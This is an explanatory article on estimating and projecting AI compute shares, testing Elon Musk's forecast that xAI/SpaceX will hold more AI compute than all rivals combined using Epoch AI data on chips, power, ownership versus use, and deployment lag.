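# Could one company hold more AI compute than all its rivals combined? How to estimate and project compute shares

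## The claim that one company could pass all others, and the terms needed to test it

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. A few companies own most of it. They rarely publish how many chips they have, so outsiders estimate the totals from sales figures, satellite images and scattered company statements. On December 24, 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok chatbot, wrote on the social network X that "xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else combined in <5 years". That sets a deadline of December 2030 at the latest. *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else*, published by Tom's Hardware, reproduces the post, which was a reply to a user who had called xAI the best team to join and praised its efficiency and scale. Musk gave no figure, and he did not specify which rivals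 he meant or whether "have" means own or use.

Five months earlier, in July 2025, Musk had set xAI a numerical target of "50 million in units of H100 equivalent-AI compute", to be "online within 5 years" and with much better power efficiency (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs*). The H100 is an Nvidia processor, and the target measures computing capacity, so xAI could reach it with far fewer than 50 million physical chips. At the time, xAI was training Grok on about 230,000 chips, by Musk's own count. He repeated the goal in August 2025 and added "Eventually, billions" (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk doubles down on goal of 50 million H100-equivalent GPUs*).

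The July target is an absolute amount of compute, while the December forecast compares xAI's compute with everyone else's, so either could come true without the other. If xAI met its target of 50 million H100-equivalents and everyone else had 200 million combined, xAI would hold a fifth of the world total.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026), so any test of the two statements now has to cover SpaceX. That same month, Musk made a looser version of the forecast in an interview reported by Fortune (2026). He said that if some of his predictions came true, SpaceX would launch "more AI than the cumulative amount on earth of everything else combined". Unlike his December forecast, this one compares computers in orbit with computers on the ground.

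### More than everyone else means more than half

Write C for the company's compute and R for the compute of everyone else, so that the world total is C + R. Musk's condition is C > R. Adding C to both sides gives 2C > C + R, and dividing by twice the world total gives

C / (C + R) > 1/2.

The reverse also holds, so the two conditions are equivalent. This makes the claim much easier to test, because it takes only an estimate of the company's compute and an estimate of the world total, not a separate estimate for each rival. The largest company can still be far from a majority. A company with a quarter of the total has one third as much compute as everyone else combined, and a company with a third of the total has half as much. The world total includes the company's own chips, and the company can add chips every year and still lose share if everyone else's compute grows at a faster rate.

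A company with most of the world's AI chips could attempt training runs that nobody else could match. Scale matters here because the compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, mainly because developers used larger and larger machines, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model can work at once, whether for customers or on the company's own code and research. Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. In such a shortage, the majority holder could run more AI workers than all its competitors together. A majority share may also bring bargaining power, though this is more of an inference. The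 price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may be paying SpaceX a large premium for one of its data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, which limits what SpaceX can demand, as TechRadar reported in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*. Large buyers may have influence too. Nvidia has told investors that a single AI company's cloud purchases contributed "a meaningful amount of our revenue", and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the company as very likely OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A buyer of more than half the world's chips would presumably have even more influence over prices and delivery dates.

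### Chips, data centers and who pays for them

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in a neural network. Many AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed for video games. Developers use AI chips to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and for inference, which means running the finished model. Ordinary devices are far too slow to train large models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years, if it were possible at all.

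An AI data center is a group of buildings full of these chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. The chips sit close together in cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large chillers or cooling towers outside, which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI expects one of the biggest sites, the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, to need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and to cost $32 billion.

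According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips supply much of the rest. AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also make AI chips.

The main buyers are the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent it to other companies over the internet (the "cloud"), supply it to their own AI laboratories, and use it to run everyday products such as search and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI described the market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not establish which of these uses is the largest. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave also buy chips, as do companies in China.

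An AI developer is a company or division that trains leading models, whether or not it owns any chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are developers but not hyperscalers, and their cloud partners own virtually all the compute they use. Google is a hyperscaler with a developer inside it, Google DeepMind, which has to share Google's chips with paying cloud customers and the rest of the company. SpaceX is harder to classify. xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used, but Epoch AI's records now list SpaceX as the owner of xAI's first large data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and Anthropic as its user. Those chips count as owned compute for SpaceX and used compute for Anthropic, so anyone claiming that one company has a majority of AI compute has to specify whether they mean compute owned or compute used.

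### Units for chips, power and money

A plain count of chips says little, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts every fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵).

The last figure is the H100's own peak. An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in only eight binary digits each, a coarse format that is accurate enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts one million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e. At that ratio, xAI could reach 50 million H100e with about 22 million chips as fast as the TPUv7 (own calculation). According to Epoch AI, the H100 became the reference because it was the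 most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's data sheets usually give a speed twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip part of the arithmetic, so Epoch AI halves that figure before comparing chips. All of these speeds are theoretical peaks that real workloads do not reach, and a different measure of computing power could change the companies' shares.

Companies often announce their plans in gigawatts, which can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment (chips, servers and network). Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For a data center with Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the GPUs by 1.53 to get server power, then by 1.14 to get IT power, and then by 1.4 to get facility power. A GPU that draws about 1,200 watts thus needs nearly 2,100 watts of IT power and about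 2,900 watts of facility power. The last multiplier varies by owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 for hyperscalers because their buildings waste less power. With a multiplier of 1.4, one gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.2 million H100e of these chips, while one gigawatt of facility power supports less than 0.9 million (own calculation from Epoch AI's figures).

These layers are easy to mix up. Tom's Hardware multiplied 50 million H100s by 700 watts each to get 35 gigawatts for Musk's target, but 700 watts covers only the chip itself. At the roughly 1,450 watts of IT power that Epoch AI assigns to each H100, the same fleet would need about 73 gigawatts before any cooling (own calculation). Newer chips need much less power for the same work, which is presumably why Musk mentioned power efficiency.

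A company's share of compute also depends on whether we measure the stock or the flow. The stock is the installed base, meaning all AI chips in operation on a given date. The flow is new capacity, meaning the chips that owners add during a period. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* that new capacity was doubling every nine months, a figure that described quarterly chip sales and not the installed base. A company can add most of the new capacity and still own far less than half of the installed base. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and one company owns 10 of them. Over the next year the world adds 60 units, and the company takes 40 of those, or two thirds of the new capacity. It then owns 50 units out of 160, or 31% (own calculation, with invented numbers).

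At any given time, more chips have been sold than are running, because each chip must be delivered to a data center and installed before it can be used. This delay is called the deployment lag. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. With a three-month lag, only about 16 million of these would have been running by then, and with a six-month lag, about 12 million. The lag is uncertain and seems to change. In May 2025, CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said installation took a matter of weeks. Dividing one company's running chips by all the chips sold worldwide therefore understates that company's share.

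Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. Such figures can be used to convert a spending plan into a rough estimate of capacity. But the buyer of the assets reports the capex, so a developer that rents a great deal of compute can report very little, while its cloud provider reports a lot. Large companies' totals also include spending unrelated to AI.

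Testing a claim like Musk's requires deciding whose compute to count and in which unit, then estimating the world total and how much the largest owners and AI developers hold. Growth rates for the company and the world then show when, if ever, the company would pass half the world total, and what share of new capacity it would need to add to get there. Those results can then be compared with the stated plans of SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

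## Choosing what to compare: owner or user, which rivals, which unit

Epoch AI's estimates support three different figures for OpenAI's share of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned close to none of the world's AI compute but used about 11% of it, and it accounted for about 28% of the compute used by the five leading developers. Changing the unit can change a share by about as much.

### Owning, using and controlling

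A company owns a chip if the chip is its asset, uses it if the company's own work runs on it, and controls it if the company can decide what runs on it next, for example by moving it from serving customers to training a new model. A company that buys chips for its own laboratory owns, uses and controls them, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use.

Epoch AI estimates ownership and use separately. Its ownership figures are meant to show which companies control the world's compute, so it assigns chips informally rather than by strict legal or financial criteria. If a technology company shares a data center with outside investors, as xAI does at some sites and Meta will at Hyperion, which is under construction, the chips may still count as the company's own. Chips that a developer rents count as the cloud company's, not the developer's. The user figures assign chips to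 the developer that uses them for research, training or inference, whoever owns them.

Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that SpaceX owns and Anthropic rents, shows how much the choice between owner and user can matter. It holds about 300,000 H100e, and Anthropic has agreed to rent all of it along with part of the larger Colossus 2, Epoch AI reported in May 2026. The lease doesn't change how much compute each company owns, but it moves compute that SpaceX could use to Anthropic, so the difference between what the two use changes by twice the size of the data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts SpaceX's AI division at 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic at 1.19 million. If Anthropic had already been renting Colossus 1 then, SpaceX would have used about 315,000 and Anthropic about 1.49 million. Anthropic would have used nearly five times as much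 compute as SpaceX instead of roughly twice as much (own calculation).

Anthropic controls what runs on the chips during the lease, and SpaceX gets them back when the lease ends. A company could own more than half of the world's AI compute and still use less of it than its tenants do.

Whether we assign chips to their owners or their users, we should count each chip only once. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks Nvidia chips by owner or operator and does not count rented clusters again under their tenants. Adding SpaceX's owned compute to Anthropic's used compute would count Colossus 1 twice and make the world total too large.

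Compute is harder to assign to one company when a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers. Businesses can buy access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft, for example, and to Anthropic's Claude models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The chips that answer their requests are in the cloud company's data centers. OpenAI has no operational control over the Microsoft chips used this way, so it cannot switch them to research when it wants to train a new model. But such chips can earn money for the developer, which is also the purpose of the developer's own inference chips.

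OpenAI and Anthropic account for these sales differently. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models, and it did not pay for the chips. Anthropic books all the revenue from its partners' sales of Claude, pays for the chips, and records the partners' share as an expense. Epoch AI follows each company's practice, so it counts partner-run chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. It estimates that this choice may change a developer's total by around 10–25%. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from these sales, which weakens the case for counting the Microsoft chips as OpenAI's.

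The different treatment makes Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than it would under a single rule. By Epoch AI's medians, OpenAI used about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks partner-run inference made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, and without it the ratio would be about 1.6. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's chips would add about 25% to OpenAI's total. If we included partner-run chips for both companies, the ratio could reach 1.8 (own calculation). These adjustments would not bring either company near half of the world total, but they could easily change a ranking of developers with similar fleets.

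An AI division gets only part of its parent company's compute. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 46% of the Google chips then in operation, with a 90% range of 32–67%. That comes to 1.58 million H100e, or about 10% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide, assuming a three-month deployment lag (own calculation). Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, used about half of Meta's running chips plus a small amount of rented compute.

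In both cases, Epoch AI leaves out chips that serve the core business, such as those used to recommend posts and advertisements. It also leaves out chips that Google rents to outsiders, including Anthropic, but counts the chips in Google's cloud that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI admits that this boundary is imprecise, since DeepMind's research may also improve Google's advertising systems.

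Unlike OpenAI, these divisions belong to companies that could reassign chips to them. Google's management could move chips from its advertising systems to DeepMind, though it would presumably lose some advertising revenue. OpenAI cannot do the same with Microsoft's chips. DeepMind's current use is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Google could give it in an emergency, and Google's whole fleet is an overestimate because outside customers have contracts for part of it.

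### Which companies count as rivals

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. That was 11% of the 16 million running worldwide and 28% of the 6.13 million that the five leading developers used together. OpenAI would have needed about 2.5 times its compute to exceed the other four developers combined, and about 8.2 times to exceed everyone else in the world, assuming in both cases that nobody else's compute changed (own calculations).

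The choice of rivals affects the result more than the uncertainty in the estimates does. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. With everything else held at the central estimates, that is 8% to 14% of the world total or 22% to 33% of the five developers' use, and these two ranges do not overlap (own calculation).

The gap exists because the five developers together used only about 38% of the compute running worldwide (own calculation). Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, which includes the recommendation systems at Google and Meta, smaller AI developers, companies that run freely available models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. Whether these users count as rivals depends on the question. A chip used to recommend Instagram videos does not help anyone train a competitor to ChatGPT unless Meta reassigns it. But it is still part of the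 supply, so it matters when estimating how much of the market one buyer could corner.

The set of five also has no Chinese developers, and Epoch AI knows little about the AI laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon, which could be large given the size of their parents. So OpenAI's 28% is probably too high as a share of all serious AI development. Excluding Chinese compute would not change the world comparison much. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total at roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. Even if all of that had been running at the end of 2025, removing it from the world total would raise OpenAI's share only from 11% to about 13% (own calculation).

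A weaker claim is that a company has more compute than any single rival. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI was about 10% higher than for DeepMind, so OpenAI may have met this condition, but the ranges for the two overlap so much that DeepMind could well have been ahead. In 2025, having more compute than all rivals combined would have required eight times as much as having more than any single rival.

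Musk's phrase "everyone else" most naturally means the whole world. On that reading, the total has to include chips at companies that don't train leading models.

### Chips, gigawatts, operations and dollars

OpenAI and Anthropic are good for comparing units because they rent different kinds of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's fleet was probably about half Amazon Trainium2 chips by power, with the rest Nvidia chips and Google TPUs.

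| Unit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, end of 2025 (own rough calculation) | 1.1–1.2 million | 1.2 million | about the same |
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| Peak 8-bit operations, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 68% |
| Cloud compute spending during 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |

The chip counts are crude. They come from dividing Epoch AI's power estimates by the IT power of typical chips, and treating all of Anthropic's other chips as Nvidia's. But Anthropic could have as many chips as OpenAI and still have much less compute, because a Trainium2 performs about two thirds as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, while Nvidia's newer GB200 performs about 2.5 times as many as an H100.

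Chip counts are even less useful when they include chips unsuited to AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued on a podcast that China already has enough compute for leading AI models, and said it makes 60% of the world's "mainstream chips". ChinaTalk objects that such a figure includes the chips in cars and washing machines, and recommends comparing operations per second instead.

Power is easier to observe than chips, since companies announce it and outsiders can estimate it from the equipment at a site. But power doesn't track compute exactly, because newer chips do more work per watt. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power grew about 9.5 times, while its compute in H100e grew about 17 times. A company with older chips than its rivals will therefore have a larger share of power than of compute.

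Comparing one company's power use with a world total can also distort its share if only one of the figures includes servers and networking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that all the AI chips it tracked would draw over 10 GW, before any overhead for servers and data centers. Epoch AI believes OpenAI's 1.9 GW is most likely IT power, which includes server and network overheads. With those overheads added, the world's chips would draw over 17 GW, and OpenAI's share would be about 11% (own calculation). Dividing 1.9 GW by the chip-only 10 GW would give 19%.

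The gap between the two companies is widest in dollars, partly because the spending figures cover a whole year while the other figures are for its last day. If Anthropic added most of its compute late in 2025, it would have paid for only a few months of that compute. Anthropic's 1.4 GW figure is also less certain than OpenAI's figure for itself, because it comes from a memo OpenAI sent its investors about a competitor.

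Comparing companies by spending would understate the compute of Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, and of customers who rent those chips at a good price. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Amazon's Trainium2 chips bought about 4.4 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100s or H200s. For Google's TPU v6e, the figure was about 5.9 times.

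Peak operations per second avoid most of these problems, and Epoch AI publishes them for both owners and users. H100e is therefore the most practical unit for measuring a share of the world total. Its one large weakness is that a chip's arithmetic speed may not be what limits its output.

### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which measures how much inference a chip can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their operations per second. The results are in units of Nvidia's GB300, a recent chip, instead of the H100.

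The index is based on the work of AI agents, models that carry out long, multi-step tasks such as writing software. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("The total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6 times in a year"), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text that the system has already processed and stored. The model then handles about 1,000 new tokens. The index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once.

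The chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored results for the earlier text to produce each new token. With 262,000 tokens of history, those results take up a lot of memory. Memory capacity then limits how many requests fit on a chip, and memory speed limits how quickly the chip can answer them. Much of the chip's arithmetic capacity may sit idle while data is being read. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, says agents' long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, so the system has to move stored results efficiently to slower memory or between machines.

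Large models do not fit on one chip, so the chips that share a model have to exchange data at every step, and a slow connection delays them all. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test of Nvidia's B200 chip running the model DeepSeek R1. Each chip produced 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack where fast links joined 72 chips. Each chip would count the same in H100e in either setup, because its peak number of operations per second did not change.

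*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, estimates that the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times by the new index (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but only 2.6 times by peak 8-bit operations. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. By the index, one GB300 can do as much inference as eight H200s. By peak operations, a Blackwell chip is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100.

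Using the index instead of peak compute can also change a company's share a great deal. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips accounted for 50% of the world's peak compute but about 73% of its inference capacity by the index. A company that owned only Blackwell chips could pass half of the world's inference capacity with about 34% of its peak compute. A company that owned every other AI chip would have half of the peak compute but only 27% of the inference capacity (own calculations). Blackwell's advantage will shrink as newer chips arrive, but Epoch AI expects the next step to be smaller, and estimates that Nvidia's VR200 will provide about 2.2 times as much inference capacity as a GB300.

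These modelled values can be far from what a chip achieves in practice. When Epoch AI checked the index against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half of the predicted throughput. Such errors would leave shares unchanged only if every chip fell short by the same proportion, and there is little reason to expect that, because the index does not account for how mature a chip's software is. Wing VC describes an AMD chip that served one model at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after three software changes and no hardware changes.

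Measured throughput is hard to compare because it depends on how fast each user needs an answer. In a test that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, published in November 2026, a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips produced nearly 49,000 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or about 32 for each. With only five requests, each received 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to about 800 (Nexithon Technologies, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix*, 2026). Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, sets a required speed, replays recorded sessions of coding agents, and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at that speed. This is closer to what a customer would want to know, but it requires access to the hardware, and nobody has tested whole company fleets this way.

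### Matching the comparison to the question

To judge whether a developer leads in training, the most relevant figure is the compute it can assign to training. This excludes inference chips run by partners, which the developer cannot reassign. Peak operations are a reasonable unit because training processes many tokens at once and keeps the arithmetic units busier than agent work does. The comparison should be with other leading developers, with some allowance for parent companies like Google that could move more chips to their AI divisions.

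Revenue depends on how many customers a developer can serve, so the Inference Performance Index is a better guide to revenue. Chips run by partners belong in the total as long as the developer earns money from them. A company can have market power by owning chips that others need to rent, or by being a customer that spends a great deal, even if it owns no chips.

| Question | Whose compute | Compared with | Unit |
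|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads in training? | Compute the developer uses and can reassign | Other leading developers | Peak operations (H100e) |
| Who can earn the most from running models? | Used compute, plus partner-run chips that bring in revenue | All companies that sell access to models | Inference Performance Index, or measured throughput |
| Who has market power as a landlord? | Owned compute available to rent | All compute available to rent | H100e, or the index for inference customers |
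| Who has market power as a customer? | Purchases of chips and cloud compute | All buyers | Dollars per year |

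## Estimating the world's total AI compute

Nobody counts the world's AI chips directly. Epoch AI works out the total mainly from sales, because the largest chip makers report revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips they sold. For most chip models, the calculation takes two steps:

units sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price

H100e = units sold × peak speed relative to an H100

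Epoch AI then adds up the results for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer. The sum covers all the chips these companies have sold or delivered, including those that are not yet running.

### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which consists mainly of the H100 and H200, is the best-documented part of the total. Nvidia divides its data-center revenue into networking and "compute", which is mostly GPUs and servers. Compute revenue came to about $264 billion between February 2022 and October 2025 (own addition). Nvidia doesn't consistently break this down by chip model, but its executives comment on the mix when they present results. For the quarter ending in April 2025, for example, they said the newer Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of data-center compute revenue. From such comments, Epoch AI attributes about $126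 billion to the H100 and H200. At an average price of about $30,000, that gives

$126 billion ÷ $30,000 per chip = 4.2 million chips

4.2 million chips × 1.0 = 4.2 million H100e.

The factor is 1.0 because the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100.

The price is the least reliable number here. Published estimates for an H100 run from about $20,000 to $40,000, depending on the year, the buyer and whether the price includes part of a server. At $25,000, the same revenue would mean 5 million chips. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion through October 2025, which is also $25,000 each, though both of his figures look rounded. Epoch AI uses $27,000–35,000 for 2023 and $22,000–30,000 for 2025, and its full model gives 4.3 million chips.

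For Blackwell, the model gives 2.54 million chips through October 2025, while Huang's figures imply 3 million. His slide showed 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip as separate GPUs. With each Blackwell chip counted as 2.5 H100s, Epoch AI's model gives 10.7 million H100e for the two generations together, and Nvidia's counts give 11.5 million, or about 8% more (own calculation). The two totals are fairly close, and they cover the largest part of the world total.

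Google designs its TPUs but buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue to estimate how many Google bought. Broadcom sold about $20 billion of AI semiconductors in 2025. Roughly 65% of that was custom AI chips, and Google probably bought about 90% of those, which comes to around $12 billion. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of its parts and divides by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The number of chips depends heavily on which TPUs Google bought. $12 billion would buy about 2.9 million of the v6e, at $4,100 each, but only 1 million of the more powerful v7, at $12,000 each (own calculation).

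Estimates made without good sales data can be far off. Epoch AI first estimated from satellite images of data centers, company statements and analyst reports that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed number, an error of about 0.7 million H100e, or 5% of the world total that Epoch AI had published the month before (own calculation).

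AMD reports AI chips and ordinary server processors together, so Epoch AI estimates the AI share using AMD's statement that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, it relies on analysts who estimate units directly and whose figures differ widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and arrives at 530,000 H100e for that year. An error in the Huawei estimate would not change the world total much, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

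Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by running simulations that repeatedly draw random values for revenue, prices and product mix from plausible ranges. The resulting 90% ranges are for particular chips and periods, and most extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Some of the errors should cancel out when the estimates are added, so the world total is probably less uncertain than its parts, but a mistake about Nvidia's prices would affect more than half of the total.

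### From chips sold to chips running

Epoch AI estimates how many of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were installed by then by assuming a lag between sale and installation. A three-month lag includes only the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September, and a six-month lag only the 12 million sold by the end of June.

The lag matters this much because sales grow so fast. Chip makers sold about 8 million of the 20 million H100e in the last six months of 2025 (own calculation). With slow growth, six months of sales would be a small part of the stock.

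The estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI comes from the power capacity of its data centers, so it covers running chips, and the world total should do the same. OpenAI's share then depends on the lag (own calculation; the five-week row assumes steady sales within the quarter):

| Assumed lag | World total running, end of 2025 | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | 8.7% |
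| Five weeks | 18.4 million H100e | 9.5% |
| One quarter | 16 million H100e | 10.9% |
| Two quarters | 12 million H100e | 14.5% |

Going from one quarter to two raises OpenAI's share from about 11% to about 15%, although OpenAI has the same chips in both cases.

The best evidence on the lag between acquiring chips and running them comes from CoreWeave. Epoch AI models its lag as one quarter in the first half of 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. The estimate is partly a judgement about incentives, since each chip costs $30,000 or more and a company adding tens of thousands a quarter has good reason not to leave them in storage. With a five-week lag, CoreWeave would have owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and had 781,000 of them running.

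CoreWeave may be faster than most companies. Its lag also leaves out part of the delay, because Nvidia often sells to companies that assemble servers and books the revenue when they receive the chips, before the servers reach the data center. A lag of one quarter therefore seems a reasonable central assumption for the world, and two quarters a cautious one. Neither total includes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet delivered, which are part of an inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

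### The total in 2026

By mid-2026, chip makers had sold about 31 million H100e (own calculation). This is the 12 million sold by mid-2025 multiplied by 2.6, the growth in peak operations that Li found for the following year. Epoch AI later estimated that quarterly additions of capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, additions rise from roughly 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to 5 million and then 6.3 million in the next two quarters, which also brings the total to 31 million. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but both growth rates come from Epoch AI's sales data, so they would share any error in it.

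The 31 million figure is for chips sold. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 25 million H100e were running in mid-2026. If the lag is two quarters, about 20 million were. These figures exclude Nvidia's Rubin generation because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

### What the total leaves out

Several companies make AI chips that Epoch AI does not count. Epoch AI thinks all the uncounted chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, though it describes its research on most of these companies as limited. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft has said little about how many of its Maia chips it uses. Intel missed a sales target of only $500 million for its Gaudi chips in 2024. Groq, a start-up, told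 investors to expect $500 million in revenue for 2025. Cerebras has a large contract with OpenAI but has published little about its shipments.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips from eight Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, that Epoch AI's total leaves out. These chips come to about 160,000 H100e, or 0.8% of 20 million (own calculation). This is consistent with Epoch AI's view, but doesn't show whether that view holds for American companies. If the missing share were the full 10%, the running total at the end of 2025 would be 17.8 million H100e instead of 16 million, and OpenAI's share would fall from 10.9% to 9.8% (own calculation).

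Epoch AI's count also has gaps for the companies it covers. It starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Epoch AI left out Amazon's Trainium3, which went on general sale in December 2025, for lack of evidence about volumes. The total also excludes gaming GPUs and ordinary computers, which can run small models but are poorly suited to large ones.

On the other hand, Epoch AI never subtracts broken or retired chips, which makes its total too high. A typical AI chip probably lasts three to six years, so some of the chips sold in 2022 may already be gone, but they hardly affect the total. Nvidia's compute revenue from February 2022 to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, and most of it came from the A100, which cost $10,000–15,000 and has about a third of an H100's peak speed. If owners had scrapped everything Nvidia sold that year, the world total would be lower by about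 0.3 million H100e, or less than 2%. Scrapping the next year's chips too would remove roughly another 6% (own calculations). Retirements will matter more when the much larger purchases of 2024 and 2025 reach the end of their lives.

The world total already includes Nvidia chips smuggled to China, because Nvidia recorded their sale before they were smuggled. They don't belong on the list of missing compute, but they are attributed to the wrong owners.

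### China as a test of the estimates

The method is probably least reliable in China, where owners have reasons to hide chips and much of the supply comes from companies that disclose little. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has officially sold about 400,000 H100e to Chinese customers since 2022, and that Huawei produced about 710,000 in 2024 and 2025. Together that is about 1.1 million, or just over 5% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 (own calculation). ChinaTalk estimates a total of about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

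| Source of compute | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.40 million H100e (Nvidia only) | 0.46 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.71 million (Huawei only) | 0.90 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million, estimated separately | 0.45 million |
| Chips rented abroad | Counted under the cloud company | 1.03 million |

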